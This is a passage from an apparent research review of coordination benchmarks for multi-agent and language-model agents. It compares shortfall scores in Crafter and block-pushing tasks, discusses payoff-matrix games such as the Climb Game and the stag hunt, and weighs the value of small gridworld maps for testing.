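To show why joint attempts fail, the study scores the shortfall on each requirement from 0 (enough agents met it) to 1 (none did). In Crafter, the average shortfall for acting at the same time was never above 0.06. For standing close enough, it was between 0.25 and 0.47 with GPT-5.4 and at most 0.18 with the smaller models. The smaller models spent much of their time on wood, which one agent can collect alone, so their lower shortfall doesn't mean they were better at positioning.

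In the block-pushing task, the language models' timing shortfall ranged from 0.12 to 0.64, whereas the Crafter results alone might suggest that they have no trouble with timing. The stronger model also lost its clear lead in block-pushing. With three agents, GPT-5.4 scored 1 under every form of organisation, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 3 under two of the three. The best score, 6, came from six GPT-5.4 agents with a leader. The paper gives no spread for these scores, so small differences mean little.

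Neither grid has the AFG's central danger. If too few agents push a block, it stays where it is and they lose some time. There seems to be no published gridworld test that gives language-model agents a best joint choice with a heavy penalty for a mismatch. The closest tests use payoff tables without a grid:

- Lin and colleagues included the Climb Game and the Penalty Game among the tests for their policies written as code.
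- *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) has models play the stag hunt and other games without communication or any record of earlier rounds.
- *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a game with separate rewards in which each agent either pays 0.10 to make a query or works locally. Two agents that query earn 0.55 each, and two that work locally earn 0.35. If only one queries, it loses 0.10 and its partner earns 0.50.

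The penalty in the query game is small, but an agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure that its partner will. The threshold for choosing the explosive in the Climb Game is 73% when the partner's alternative is B. The query game's threshold is so high because working locally yields almost as much reward as querying when the partner queries.

A language model can also read in the payoff table that (A, A) earns 11, while an independent learner has to infer the value of A from a long series of penalties. The model's correct choice could even come from memory, since the Climb Game has been in print since 1998 and descriptions of the stag hunt are common in training text.

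A designer could check for this by changing the payoffs but keeping the same story. If two extinguishers became the best pair in the firefighting task and the models still chose explosives, they would be following the story or a remembered solution. To test whether the models can overcome relative overgeneralisation, the designer would also have to hide the payoff table and let each model learn from its own rewards over many episodes.

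### What small grids are good for

Small tasks are quick to repeat, whereas one method that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested took an average of 19 days to train in the warehouse tasks. Small maps can also have a known best score. A score of 6 on the laser map would be hard to interpret without knowing that 9 was possible. Yasir and colleagues could also change one feature of their map at a time, which let them trace most of the failures to the stag's movement.

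The main argument against small grids is that researchers can fit a method to the features of one task. NUI-DDQN, for example, relies on item labels and reward gaps that the AFG happens to provide. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw signs of such fitting to StarCraft and football benchmarks. They did not examine methods developed on small grids, but the same could happen there, especially when researchers choose settings and report results on the same map.

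This objection matters less when the aim is to refute a general claim. For example, one 5 by 5 grid where cooperation stays hard under central control disproves the claim that central control always makes cooperation easy. Showing that a method solves coordination problems takes much more evidence, because a method can pass on one map and fail on another with the same payoffs.

A researcher could easily produce many AFG maps by moving the walls and equipment, adding a row of cells, or changing how far agents can see, checking each time that two explosives remain the best choice. They could tune each method on some of these maps and keep the rest for a single final test. Varying the penalty as well would show whether a method works for the payoff structure in general or only for the numbers in the original table.
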